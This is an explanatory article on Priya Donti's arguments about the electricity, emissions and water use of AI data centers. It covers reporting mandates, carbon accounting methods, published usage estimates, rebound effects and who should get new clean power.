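# Priya Donti on the energy demand of AI and data centers

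## Who Priya Donti is and how they divide up AI's effects on climate

Priya Donti is an assistant professor of electrical engineering and computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who develops machine learning for power grids. In 2019 Donti co-founded Climate Change AI, a nonprofit that trains, connects and funds people who apply AI to climate problems. Donti also criticizes how the AI industry is growing. AI models run in data centers, buildings full of computers that store data and run software, which use a growing share of the world's electricity. Since 2023 Donti has argued, mostly in interviews, that companies should have to report what AI consumes, that data centers are not automatically entitled to clean power, and that expanding very large models is not justified just because some AI is useful for climate work.

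Concern about inequality led Donti to climate change. Donti told MIT that childhood trips from Massachusetts to see family in India showed how unequally people live, and that a high school biology class later taught that climate change would make this worse. At Harvey Mudd College, Donti planned to work on materials for solar panels, but became interested in computer science and came across British researchers who argued that grids would need AI to absorb renewable energy. Donti then earned a joint PhD in computer science and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University. Since September 2023, Donti has been at MIT, working on algorithms that balance a grid's supply and demand when much of the supply depends on the weather.

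Climate Change AI began during Donti's PhD. The computer scientist David Rolnick gathered a group, including Donti, to write *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning*, a survey of where the technology might help. Hundreds of people came to the accompanying workshop, and many wanted to know how to find collaborators and money. Donti recalled in Pioneers of AI's *We have a power grid problem. Can AI fix it?* (2026) that the nonprofit grew out of those questions.

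So the criticism comes from someone whose research and nonprofit are both based on the idea that AI is useful. Donti also builds small, specialized models for grids and thinks such models deserve more of the investment. That is a reason to check the argument against other people's evidence, but not to reject it.

### The public record

Donti does not seem to have published an op-ed or given testimony on AI's energy use, and was not among the speakers when EESI, the Environmental and Energy Study Institute, held a policy briefing on AI and climate in September 2025. The record consists of interviews, talks and papers with co-authors. The main items, in order:

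- **July 5, 2023.** Roberts (2023), in *How can AI help with climate change?*, interviewed Donti for an hour on the podcast Volts. This is still the most detailed account of how Donti thinks about AI's footprint.
- **March 27, 2024.** Bashir, Donti and colleagues (2024), in *The Climate and Sustainability Implications of Generative AI*, called for a systematic comparison of the technology's benefits and costs. Donti is one of eight authors, so the positions in it are joint ones.
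- **July 10, 2024.** Donti told EcoWatch, an environmental news site, that AI's carbon and hardware footprint is real and needs attention, but spent most of the interview on AI's climate uses.
- **May 8, 2025.** Donti (2025), in *Advancing AI for Energy Applications*, addressed a seminar at EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry. Nearly all the slides concern AI on the grid. AI's own footprint gets one box in the closing diagram.
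- **August 26, 2025.** Pillay (2025), in *Priya Donti*, profiled Donti for the TIME100 AI, the magazine's list of influential people in the field. The profile covers the grid research and the nonprofit, whose summer school had 16,000 registered participants, and leaves data centers out.
- **September 2, 2025.** In a statement that Climate Change AI (2025) released about the TIME list, Donti said AI can be an asset "only if its development is guided by actual climate needs and planetary limits".
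- **January 2026.** In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Donti said that society's investments in AI do not match the benefits it wants from AI.
- **March 11, 2026.** On Pioneers of AI, Donti told the host, Rana el Kaliouby, of being worried by the scale of data center construction, and annoyed by the claim that building ever larger models will pay off for climate and health.
- **Apparently mid-2026.** Ganguly, in *MIT's Priya Donti on How AI can help Boost Renewable Energy*, put it to Donti that AI consumes a lot of energy. Donti's answer, in the edited version that Outlook Business printed, lists climate uses and does not take up the consumption.

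### Three levels of effect

Most of these statements are based on a scheme that Kaack, Donti and colleagues set out in *Aligning artificial intelligence with climate change mitigation* (2022). Lynn Kaack, of the Hertie School in Berlin, led the work, which came out in *Nature Climate Change* some months before the release of ChatGPT. The scheme sorts AI's effects on greenhouse gas emissions by how they come about. It mainly covers the effects of algorithms and leaves out those of data collection and of digital technology in general.

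The first level is computing and hardware. When a company builds a language model, power plants emit carbon dioxide to generate electricity for the chips and the cooling, and factories have already emitted some making the chips.

The second level covers the immediate effects of particular applications. Donti's example on Volts was Open Climate Fix, a British nonprofit that worked with the grid operator National Grid ESO. It fed past data, weather models and images of cloud cover into machine learning models that forecast solar output and electricity demand. Donti believed that the error in the demand forecasts had fallen by about half. Better forecasts make it easier to run a grid on solar power. But oil and gas companies use the same kind of technology to model what lies underground and to tune drilling and pipelines. Donti cited a 2020 Greenpeace estimate that AI would generate $425 billion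 for that industry by 2025, and told EcoWatch that they had seen no later check on that number. In the closing diagram of the EPRI talk, Donti splits this level into two boxes, one for applications that serve climate action and one for applications that raise emissions.

The third level covers changes across society. Self-driving cars, for example, could raise emissions if they make private, gasoline-powered travel more convenient, or lower them if they carry people to trains and buses. Donti thinks the outcome is undecided and that policy can shape it. Other examples are targeted advertising and on-demand delivery, which encourage people to consume more, and the spread of good or bad information about climate.

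The line between the second and third levels is blurry. In the conversation with Roberts, Donti counted an oil company's AI-driven marketing as an application and the general rise in consumption from AI-driven advertising as a society-wide change. The difference seems to be whether an analyst can trace the effect to one user of one system.

### Why the measurable part may not be the largest

Roberts quoted a line from one of Donti's papers, that the "impacts that are easiest to measure are likely not those with the largest effects", and asked Donti what it meant. Donti's reasoning is roughly that computing is the easiest to measure, because somebody owns the machines and can meter them. Applications are harder to measure. To know what a better solar forecast saved, an analyst needs a baseline, an account of what the grid operator would have done without it. Society-wide changes may have no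 usable baseline, since nobody can observe the same economy without AI. Yet Donti expects these changes, which alter how people travel, shop and learn about the world, to be large.

This is a judgment, since nobody has shown that an effect too diffuse to quantify is bigger than one that can be quantified. Roberts offered the automation of the early nineteenth century as a parallel, and its indirect effects did far exceed the direct ones, but one precedent is weak evidence. Kaack was more cautious when she told the Hertie School that the easiest effects to measure are "not necessarily" the largest, which is hard to dispute. The stronger version, with "likely", dates from before the current wave of data center construction, which has made the measurable effects much larger.

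People who want to play down AI's electricity use can also use this argument, saying that the real effects lie elsewhere and will be good. Bashir and colleagues warn that AI's perceived benefits can become a case for light regulation of its direct impacts. Donti does not use the argument that way. When Roberts suggested that the direct emissions might not be worth much worry because they would shrink as grids got cleaner, Donti disagreed.

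Donti is reluctant to combine the three levels into a single verdict. When Roberts pressed for a net answer, Donti said the obvious one would be that AI is bad for the climate, because it accelerates whatever systems it enters and society is struggling to meet its climate goals. But Donti thought the question led people toward choosing for or against AI as a whole, when the useful choices are about which applications to pursue and how.

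### What the computing level contains

The two main phases of energy use in computing are training, which builds a model from data, and inference, which runs the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Bashir and colleagues want any accounting to separate the two and to include the many trial versions developers train before settling on one. A single inference takes far less energy than training, but inference happens far more often. Total consumption therefore depends on how many people use a model and how heavily, which outsiders mostly cannot see.

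Energy use also depends on the kind of model. Generative AI produces text, images, video or code, usually with large, general-purpose models. A task-specific model does one job, such as forecasting solar power, and is usually far smaller. Drawing on earlier studies, Bashir and colleagues estimated that general-purpose foundation models use at least twice as much energy as more task-specific ones, and suggested that generative and multimodal tasks may take ten times more energy per inference. They added that such comparisons are hard to standardize, and both figures predate the models now in use. Noman Bashir also told MIT that a cluster of machines training generative AI might consume seven or eight times more energy than a typical computing workload.

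Donti told Pioneers of AI that a major misconception among newcomers to the field is that AI is one thing, so "AI for climate" must mean chatbots for climate. For energy, a model's size and breadth matter, not whether it generates something. For example, one grid use in Donti's EPRI slides is generating artificial time series for planning, which is a generative task but a narrow one.

Emissions from computing also come in two kinds. Operational emissions are the greenhouse gases from generating the electricity that computers and their cooling use. Embodied emissions come from making, transporting and disposing of the hardware. Donti told Roberts in 2023 that operational emissions were larger, but that reducing them can increase embodied emissions. Data center owners replace machines quickly because newer ones do the same work with less electricity. This lowers operational emissions, but raises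 embodied emissions if the old machines still had years of use in them. Bashir and colleagues expect embodied emissions to become a larger share of the total as chips become more efficient and the power supply gets cleaner. A company that reported only the emissions from its electricity would then leave out a growing part of its total.

### How much electricity data centers use

When Donti spoke to Roberts in July 2023, the available figure covered the whole information and communication technology sector, which had produced roughly 2% of global greenhouse gas emissions in 2020. Machine learning accounted for "an unknown fraction" of that. Donti explained that demand for computing had been rising fast for about a decade, but hardware efficiency had risen at a similar rate, which kept emissions roughly level. Donti warned that this balance might be ending, because developers were building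 larger models and chips were perhaps nearing physical limits.

Estimates of electricity use fit that account. Bashir and colleagues cite research estimating that data centers used 194 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2010 and 204 TWh in 2018, a rise of about 5% while capacity grew sixfold. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that tracks energy supply and demand, estimated 415 TWh for 2024, or roughly 1.5% of global power demand, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Measuring and Standardizing AI’s Energy and Environmental Footprint to Accurately Access Impacts*. In April 2025 the agency projected about 945 TWh for 2030, slightly more than Japan's consumption, according to ENN's *Responding to the Climate Impact of Generative AI*.

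| Year | Data center electricity (TWh) | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 194 | Earlier research cited by Bashir and colleagues |
| 2018 | 204 | Earlier research cited by Bashir and colleagues |
| 2022 | 460 | IEA, published 2024 |
| 2024 | 415 | IEA, published 2025 |
| 2026, projected | 620–1,050 | IEA, published 2024 |
| 2030, projected | about 945 | IEA, published 2025 |

Consumption did not fall between 2022 and 2024. The figures dropped because the agency's older series included cryptocurrency mining and the newer one excludes it. The 2018 and 2022 figures come from different research groups, and Bashir and colleagues note that even historical estimates vary widely, so consumption may not have more than doubled between those years.

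The newer pair of figures is safer to rely on. Going from 415 to 945 TWh in six years means growing about 15% a year. At that rate, data centers would use around 545 TWh in 2026, below even the bottom of the range that the agency published in 2024, although cryptocurrency explains some of that gap. In *Powering Data*, a January presentation from Columbia Business School, Kim, Farchi Behar and colleagues (2026) similarly estimate nearly 1,000 TWh for 2030, or about 3% of world demand, and expect data center use to triple by 2035.

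Researchers now have more to work with than Donti did in 2023, including a global total for data centers' energy use and a projection that several groups roughly agree on. But AI's share is still an "unknown fraction", because these totals cover everything data centers do, including ordinary storage and web services, and the companies that know the share mostly do not publish it. Donti told Roberts that the obstacle was political and organizational rather than technical, since the energy can be measured by putting instruments on hardware whose owners are already known.

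## The case for mandatory reporting of AI's energy use

Donti told Roberts in 2023 that better data was needed because machine learning's share of emissions was unknown and efficiency gains might no longer be keeping up with the growth in computing. Since companies had no incentive or obligation to publish this data, she argued that governments should write reporting standards, so that companies willing to report would know what that involves, and "more importantly" make some of the reporting mandatory.

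The proposal is fairly modest. Donti wanted the data so that she could see the trends and decide "what it makes sense to do next", and she did not ask for a cap or a tax.

Donti told Roberts that sector-specific policies help in practice because they can address a sector's own bottlenecks, though she accepted that economy-wide policies should in principle cover everything. Her argument would support special rules for AI even under a carbon price, which an economist might say makes them unnecessary because data center owners would pay for their emissions whatever they disclosed.

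Donti's point that the energy is easy to measure is more true of data centers than of individual models. A meter can record the electricity entering a data center. To work out a chatbot's share, the owner has to divide the electricity used by shared chips, cooling and idle servers among everything the data center runs, and there is more than one defensible way to do that. Donti also said that water and materials are much harder to measure than energy.

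### Who should count the emissions

A reporting rule also has to settle which companies are responsible for which emissions. Scope 3 emissions are those elsewhere in a company's supply chain or from the use of its products. When a technology company sells AI to an oil company, Donti said, both are eager to call the resulting emissions Scope 3 and outside their direct control. Her response was "by all means, double count it," making several companies responsible for the same emissions so that somebody acts. She acknowledged that there is a "genuine debate" about responsibility and that she had taken a side.

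If AI helps an oil company extract oil that releases 1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) when burned, and both the AI company and the oil company report the full amount, their reports add up to 2 million tonnes, twice what reached the atmosphere. This double counting does little harm if the aim is to give both companies a reason to act. Corporate accounts already overlap in this way because a power plant's emissions appear in both its owner's accounts and its customers'. National inventories avoid double counting by recording emissions where they occur.

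Double counting becomes a problem when someone adds up the company reports or uses them to pay for reductions. If both companies prevented the same million tonnes of emissions and each sold carbon credits for it, buyers could use 2 million tonnes of credits to offset their own emissions. So Donti's rule works for assigning responsibility, but not for counting reductions that companies can sell. Companies that share responsibility may also each leave it to the other. The Research Institute for Sustainability, summarizing a 2026 paper on how accounting standards obscured digital emissions, calls for "clearly defined responsibilities". Two companies can both have clear duties, but a law would have to spell them out.

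A similar dispute has come up over water, which power plants use in large amounts. According to Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test*, Meta is the only one of the four largest data center companies that discloses the water used to generate its electricity. The researcher Alex de Vries-Gao calculated that this water amounted to roughly 24 times what Meta's data centers used directly. Peter Gleick, who co-founded a water research nonprofit, told Axios that holding technology companies accountable for that water was "probably not totally fair", but that raising the question would speed up a switch to renewable sources that need little water. Donti's case for double counting is similarly based on what reduces emissions rather than on what is fair.

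### One data center, two totals

Even when only one company is counting, the accounting method can change the answer completely. Take a data center that draws 100 megawatts (MW) all year:

100 MW × 8,760 hours = 876,000 megawatt-hours (MWh)

If the local grid emits 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per MWh, then:

876,000 MWh × 0.4 tonnes = 350,400 tonnes of CO2

That is the location-based figure, which uses the average emissions of the local grid. The market-based figure uses the emissions attached to the electricity the company has contracted to buy. If the owner buys certificates for 876,000 MWh of wind power, the market-based total can be zero, even though the building uses the same amount of electricity and nearby power plants may burn as much gas as before.

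Computing's *Built at any cost* explains that the large cloud companies report both figures, so readers can pick the one they prefer. Bisnow's *Data Center Owners Set Ambitious Climate Targets. Emissions Are Skyrocketing Instead* found that six of the largest operators emitted 171 million tons in their latest reporting year, 30 million more than the year before. A few companies could show that their emissions had fallen by some measures, but none could show it by every plausible measure.

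A reporting law would have to specify a carbon accounting method or require both. It should also require companies to report their electricity use in megawatt-hours, which is the same under either method. The energy data Donti requests is therefore harder to game than carbon totals alone.

### What companies have published

In 2025 three developers released figures for a single use of their models. Google reported 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) for the median text prompt to Gemini. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a blog post that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 Wh, but did not define an average query. The French developer Mistral published carbon, water and materials figures for a response of about a page, including emissions of 1.14 grams of CO2-equivalent.

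These figures cannot be compared directly, because a median is not a mean, and converting either into grams of carbon requires knowing which grid supplied the power. Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2026) add in *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* that Google and Mistral did not disclose total usage or describe a representative prompt. Energy use depends heavily on the kind of prompt. In the December 2025 tests they cite, reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, used on average 30 times more energy than models without that ability.

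Total usage matters even more. Ebert and colleagues cite estimates that ChatGPT handled 2.5 billion requests a day and that GPT-5, a reasoning-enabled model from 2025, used about 18 Wh for a medium-length prompt. Those requests would use about 16 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year at 18 Wh each, or about 0.3 TWh at Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh. That fiftyfold range is too wide to help grid planners much, although the two figures describe different mixes of models and prompts, and OpenAI has since replaced those models.

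Figures for single queries also leave out most of the computing done before a model is released. Ebert and colleagues cite an estimate that 64.5% of OpenAI's 2024 compute budget went to research and development and 5.7% to final training runs.

Company-wide reports improved somewhat in 2026. Microsoft began publishing power and water metrics for individual data center locations, which de Vries-Gao called "a significant improvement in transparency". He ranked Meta first for openness, Google and Microsoft roughly tied for second, and Amazon last, partly because it does not disclose how much electricity it uses. But Amazon's sustainability chief, Kara Hurst, told Axios that every company building data centers should disclose its footprint and that Amazon would "love to see one holistic interoperable standard". If companies mean this, the remaining obstacle is the lack of a standard, which Donti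 asked for in 2023.

### Estimating from outside

In November 2026, a Harvard-led team showed how much work it takes to estimate data centers' energy use without company data. Senior author Dominici (2026) describes the method in *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI*. No public list of the largest US data centers existed, so the researchers compiled one with 403 sites and checked each against satellite images. They estimated each site's electricity use from May 2024 through April 2025. Because they could not observe how hard the machines were running, they modeled several operating scenarios. They used Environmental Protection Agency data on the power plants in each regional grid to assign emissions to each site. They deliberately did not rely on companies' sustainability reports.

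| | Central estimate | Range across scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 82 TWh | 68–99 TWh |
| Share of US electricity | 1.8% | 1.5–2.2% |
| CO2 emissions | 25.7 million tonnes | 21–31 million tonnes |

The central electricity figure comes from Edwards (2026), in *America’s biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries*, and the other numbers come from Dominici. About 54% of the electricity came from fossil fuels. Virginia had 142 of the sites, which used about a quarter of the electricity.

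Dividing emissions by electricity gives about 0.31 tonnes per MWh, so the 0.4 used in the example above assumes a somewhat dirtier grid than these sites had on average. The study's totals are in effect location-based, and companies that buy clean-power certificates would report much lower emissions.

Outside experts told the Associated Press that the results were realistic and that modeling was reasonable because companies are not open about their consumption, according to WGAU's *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (2026). Still, the upper electricity estimate is almost 50% higher than the lower one, and the owners' meter readings would close that gap. Kobie's *US hyperscale data centers use more energy than Denmark* (2026) points out that the study covers only 403 of around 5,000 US data centers. The study also does not separate AI from the other computing at those sites.

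Some coverage presented the emissions as two to three times earlier estimates. The last peer-reviewed figure, 10.5 million tonnes, was based on 2018 data, so much of the difference may be growth in emissions since then rather than a correction to earlier estimates.

An earlier paper from Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles is harder to reconcile with the new one. It attributed 105 million tonnes to 2,132 US data centers in the year to August 2024, according to the Wisconsin Energy Institute's *AI’s emissions are about to skyrocket even further*. If those included the 403 large sites and both papers were right, the other 1,700 or so would have emitted about 79 million tonnes, or roughly 70% as much per site as the largest class of data center. That seems too high, even allowing for the different periods. Without data from the operators, it is hard to tell which estimate is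 off.

### What the law requires

Eric Masanet, a professor at the Bren School at the University of California, Santa Barbara, made much the same case as Donti to a House subcommittee on February 24, 2026. In 2007, he co-led the first national data center energy study that Congress commissioned. According to the Bren School, he described operators that publish company-wide totals months late and nondisclosure agreements that hide new projects from the towns asked to host them. Federal agencies have collected and published energy data on every other major sector for decades. Masanet also pointed out that many US operators already report on individual facilities in Europe.

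The European Union has the most demanding rules. Ebert and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, data centers of 500 kilowatts or more had to report to an EU database, which publishes only aggregate numbers. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the energy used in training, but does not mention inference. A code of practice adds the computing used for inference, but developers can opt out of it. The information goes to authorities bound by confidentiality. Ebert and colleagues compared eleven jurisdictions and found none that required companies to publish the energy used in inference.

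In the United States, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, began a voluntary pilot survey of 196 data center operators in March 2026. In *Information Is Power*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Maksimov argues that voluntary surveys are not enough, pointing to the 1973 oil embargo. The government then depended on figures volunteered by the energy industry, the public distrusted them, and Congress created the agencies that became the EIA. The EIA's administrator has said the pilots will help shape a mandatory national survey, but Maksimov notes that no law requires the agency to conduct one.

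Around mid-2026, Boris Gamazaychikov, a co-author of the paper by Ebert and colleagues, told Axios that regulation was unlikely soon. But on November 27 the EIA proposed an annual survey of data centers of 1 MW or more, with about 1,400 respondents and a comment period until January 26, 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), the survey would start in 2027, and on December 1 Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which directs the EIA to include computing sites in one of its regular electricity forms.

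The survey would meet Donti's demand only if operators were required to answer it. Even then, totals for each building would not show AI's share of the energy use unless operators also had to report what their computers were used for. Maksimov wants Congress to require separate figures for training and inference.

Internationally, reporting is still voluntary. At the COP31 climate talks in November 2026, Turkey and the International Telecommunication Union launched a pledge for countries and companies to be more open about data centers' power use, water use and emissions, WGAU reported.

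### Secrecy, cost and misleading figures

Companies often treat energy data as proprietary, and critics of disclosure warn that it could reveal trade secrets. Ebert and colleagues reply that energy use depends on so many undisclosed factors, such as model design, batch sizes, caching and cooling, that a competitor could not use it to work out a company's hardware and software. This argument is persuasive for energy per query but weaker for the number of queries each system handles, which they also want published, because competitors could use that number to judge how well a product is doing. They concede that companies may consider such details commercially sensitive.

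Maksimov suggests that the EIA could anonymize and combine the data before releasing it. Masanet offered the cement industry as a precedent, since its producers share data through a program that protects trade secrets. Pooled data would be enough to see trends, which was the purpose Donti gave. But nobody can use anonymous totals to hold a particular company responsible for its emissions, so Donti's argument about responsibility requires reports that name each company.

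The burden of reporting depends on how much detail the law requires. Ebert and colleagues compare a single annual total for each AI system, which is easy to produce but hard for outsiders to check, with detailed operating data, which is easier to check but takes more work to report. They recommend requiring both. A similar American form should add little work for companies that already report in Europe. Smaller operators would have more to set up, though the 1 MW threshold would exempt the smallest.

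A more serious worry is that companies could comply and still mislead, because energy per query can fall while total energy rises. Google said in 2009 that a search used about 0.3 Wh, slightly more than the 0.24 Wh it reported for a Gemini prompt in 2025. Ebert and colleagues cite estimates that annual searches rose from 792 billion to about 5 trillion over the same period. If every search in 2025 had used Gemini, which was not the case, total energy would have risen about fivefold. (Ebert and colleagues say sixfold, which is closer to the growth in searches alone.) A law that required companies to report only energy per query would reveal the 20% improvement but not the fivefold increase in total energy.

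## Grid strain, efficiency and who gets the clean power

On Volts in July 2023, Roberts was inclined not to worry much about the emissions from AI's own computing. He suggested they might soon be "fairly low to negligible" because the power sources for data centers and chip factories were getting cleaner. Donti said she did worry. In any energy-related sector, she replied, decarbonization starts with cutting waste and improving efficiency, and the grid may not be able to cope "if every sector feels entitled to its unbounded growth in energy use."

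Donti wants less waste and greater efficiency in AI's energy use, in addition to a cleaner grid. Cutting waste means not running a model when the benefit doesn't justify the energy, and improving efficiency means using as little energy as possible for whatever is worth running.

Donti's rule covers every sector, so it doesn't really face the objection that AI is being singled out when nobody asks whether watching television or microwaving popcorn is worth the electricity. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, answer that objection by arguing that society can, and probably should, judge some uses of AI more necessary than others. A harder question for Donti is who decides what is worth running. When Roberts brought up the computing that might go into improving the position of a button on an Amazon page, she agreed that such things happen and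 said that "money speaks," but she did not say who should stop it.

So far, Donti's worry has held up better than Roberts's optimism. A grid can get cleaner on average even as new data centers make gas plants run more than they otherwise would. In August 2025, Goldman Sachs Research forecast that fossil fuels would meet about 60% of the growth in data centers' electricity demand, adding about 220 million tons of carbon emissions, according to MIT. Noman Bashir, Donti's co-author on the generative AI paper, told the Associated Press that most new data centers run on fossil fuels because companies are building them faster than the grid can add renewables, MIT News reported. Roberts's tone had changed by March 2026. In *For data centers, a little flexibility goes a long way*, Roberts (2026) spoke of "the crisis facing the electricity sector."

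### How a new data center strains a grid

A grid operator has to keep the power going into the grid equal to the power coming out at every moment. Donti told MIT News in January 2026 that this is hard because customers don't say in advance how much they will use, the weather changes how much solar and wind power is available, and the lines lose some power as heat. If supply falls too far short, the operator may have to disconnect customers to prevent a wider blackout. The grid therefore needs enough power plants and wires for its busiest hour, even if much of that capacity sits idle the rest of the year.

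A large data center can draw as much power as nearly 100,000 homes, according to Shugart (2026) in *Forecasting Data Centers' Demand*. At about 1.2 kilowatts per average US home, that is roughly 120 MW. A region would normally add that many homes over years and across many neighborhoods, but a data center connects at one point. It draws power day and night, including on hot afternoons when air conditioners are already pushing the grid to its limit. Its demand can also swing quickly, because thousands of chips working on the same training run may start and stop together.

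These loads also cluster, so AI can overload the lines in one county even if it accounts for a small share of national growth in demand. Luccioni and colleagues cite Loudoun County, Virginia, where 25 million square feet of data centers use a quarter of the state's energy. One common reply to Donti's concern is that AI accounts for only a minority of new US electricity demand, as Samaras, Strubell and Krishnan estimated in 2025. If so, restraining AI would leave most of the growth in place.

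The grid is often short of connections rather than energy. Works in Progress, a magazine, explains that before a new plant or data center can connect, the grid operator must study how it will change the flow of power. New wind and solar farms need the same studies and many of the same lines, so rapid growth in demand can delay the cleaner grid that Roberts was counting on.

### When more accuracy is worth the energy

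Donti gave Roberts a hypothetical example of waste. One model is 99.9% accurate, and getting to 99.99% takes 1,000 times more energy, which "may not be worth it in every use case." Suppose the smaller model uses 1 kilowatt-hour (kWh) to make a million predictions:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| Errors per million predictions | 1,000 | 100 |
| Energy per million predictions | 1 kWh | 1,000 kWh |

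The larger model avoids 900 errors and uses an extra 999 kWh, or about 1.1 kWh per avoided error. At 10 cents per kWh, that electricity costs 11 cents. If the grid emits 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per MWh, avoiding each error also emits about 0.44 kilograms of CO2, and a carbon price of $200 a tonne would add 9 cents.

So the larger model is worth its electricity when an error costs more than about 20 cents. A missed tumor on a medical scan costs far more than that, but a bad film recommendation probably doesn't.

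Using "1,000 times more energy" is less of a problem here than it sounds, because the smaller model uses so little. If the smaller model needed 100 kWh per million predictions instead of 1, avoiding each error would take about 111 kWh, which would cost $20 on the same assumptions, and far fewer uses would justify the larger model. It also matters when the extra energy is used. Donti was talking partly about the trial runs developers do while designing and training a model. Developers don't repeat those runs each time someone uses the model, so the energy per avoided error falls as people use it more.

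Often the two models can also be used together. If the smaller model could flag the 1% of its predictions with the lowest confidence, and these included all its errors, the larger model would only need to check those. That could avoid roughly the same 900 errors for 10 kWh. Donti mentioned other ways to save energy, such as pruning, which removes parts of a model that contribute little.

### Replacing chips early

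Newer hardware also saves electricity, but Donti pointed out that replacing machines early lowers operational emissions while raising embodied ones. Whether total emissions fall depends partly on how clean the grid is.

Suppose a server uses 10 MWh a year and a new one does the same work with 7 MWh. If the grid emits 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per MWh, replacing the server saves 1.2 tonnes a year. If making the new server emitted 3 tonnes, the savings take two and a half years to offset those emissions. On a cleaner grid that emits 0.1 tonnes per MWh, the replacement saves only 0.3 tonnes a year and takes ten years to break even, which is probably longer than the server will last.

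These numbers are illustrative, and they slightly overstate the case against the new server, since the old one would have needed replacing eventually. But they show that early replacement makes less sense as the grid gets cleaner, unless the factories get cleaner too.

Luccioni and colleagues report that AI chips can last about five years, but companies often replace them sooner to get better performance. They cite an estimate that AI will add 1.2 to 5 million tonnes of electronic waste by 2030. That is small compared with the 62 million tonnes the world produced in 2022, of which only about 22% was formally collected and recycled.

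### Does efficiency reduce total energy use?

The server example assumes that the owner does the same amount of computing after the upgrade, but owners often do more. In a rebound effect, efficiency makes something cheaper, so people use more of it and part or all of the saving disappears. Sometimes total use even rises, as the economist William Stanley Jevons observed of coal in the nineteenth century.

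Luccioni and colleagues think this rebound is happening with AI. Chips and data centers have become more efficient, yet Nvidia shipped 3.7 million AI chips in 2024, over a million more than the year before, and data centers' energy use kept rising. Efficiency did not stop the growth, but it may not have caused it either, since companies might have bought more chips anyway because AI models had become more useful. To measure the rebound, researchers would need to know how much computation companies would have bought at the old cost.

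Efficiency nearly kept pace with demand between 2010 and 2018. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that similar alarms during the dot-com boom were wrong, but they don't assume the same will be true of AI. Kim and colleagues estimate that better chips, cooling and model designs can cut data center operators' energy use by a factor of 10 to 40, but think this is unlikely to fully offset the growth in demand. They expect electricity use to triple by 2035, which would mean a thirtyfold growth in computing if efficiency improved tenfold.

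Rebound effects are a serious problem for Donti's 2023 argument, because neither of her two steps would limit the unbounded growth she objected to. Efficiency lowers the energy each task uses but doesn't reduce the number of tasks. Skipping wasteful computing may not lower total energy use either, because when chips and grid connections are scarce, a company that cancels one job frees room for another.

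### Who should get new clean power

Donti came closer to addressing this in a 2026 Pioneers of AI interview on the Masters of Scale site, where she spoke of "the data center growth that we as a society choose to accommodate." She said this growth should run on clean power, which means building solar, wind and nuclear plants. She added that society should also ask whether new renewable energy should go to data centers or whether other needs should come first.

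Take a wind farm that produces 1 TWh a year, and assume that gas plants, emitting about 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per MWh, supply whatever the wind does not:

| | Change in annual emissions |
|---|---|
| Wind farm, no new data center | −400,000 tonnes |
| Wind farm and a data center that uses 1 TWh | 0 |
| Data center, no wind farm | +400,000 tonnes |

In the second case, the data center's owner can say that it runs entirely on wind. Emissions stay the same, but without the data center they would have fallen by 400,000 tonnes.

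Other uses of clean power could save more CO2. An electric car needs about 0.3 kWh per mile, so 1 TWh would power around 3.3 billion miles of driving. If those miles replaced gasoline driving, which emits about 0.4 kilograms of CO2 per mile, that would save 1.3 million tonnes, over three times as much as displacing gas power.

The industry's best reply is that data centers pay for clean power that nobody would otherwise have built. If a wind farm exists only because a data center's owner agreed to buy its output, then without the data center there would be no wind farm either, and emissions would be the same. This argument has some merit. Kim and colleagues say data centers are the biggest buyers of renewables in the US. Luccioni and colleagues found that four technology companies accounted for almost 30% of corporate clean-power contracts worldwide in 2020. These contracts can last 20 years,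 which makes it less risky to build a wind or solar farm.

But a data center can buy a lot of clean power without causing more of it to be built. A developer with a good site might have found another buyer. And where grid connections are the bottleneck, a wind farm built for a data center may take a place that another wind farm would have used. Donti's question matters most where permits, lines or suitable land limit clean power. It matters less where money is the main obstacle, because a data center that pays for its own supply then takes much less from anyone else.

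ITIF, a technology policy think tank, is more optimistic about data centers generally. Its *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) argues that data centers can strengthen the grid and stabilize prices "if the policy framework is right." That is a big condition, and it leaves society with much the same choice Donti describes.

Donti told Pioneers of AI that clean power also does nothing to reduce water use. She suggested building data centers where water is less scarce and using alternative cooling technologies, but said she was "less of an expert in this." Her suggestions are reasonable but can conflict with her other goals, because cooling with less water often takes more electricity, and a place with plenty of water may have a dirty or crowded grid.

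Developers usually choose a site first and then wait years to find out whether the grid can handle it. In the Salata Institute's *Making room for data centers without derailing the energy transition* (2026), Shugart reports that Francesca Dominici and Le Xie at Harvard are building models to predict a data center's effects on the grid and on neighbors' health before anyone chooses a site.

### Flexible data centers

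If the grid is strained mainly during its busiest hours, data centers could use less power then. This would make them a flexible load, meaning electricity use that its owner can cut or move to another time or place when the grid is short of power. Donti told MIT News that grid operators' calculations can include this kind of flexibility, though she was not talking specifically about data centers.

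On September 16, 2026, Google, Nvidia and the software company Emerald AI launched the AI Energy Management Alliance with 18 members, including Anthropic and the utility National Grid. In *Data centers can be good citizens*, Emerald's chief executive, Sivaram (2026), argued that the US grid uses only about half its capacity on average, so it could take on another 100 gigawatts (GW) of data centers if they cut back moderately during its worst hours. In return, they would get faster connections. According to Volts, Emerald's software can slow, move or delay computing jobs on demand.

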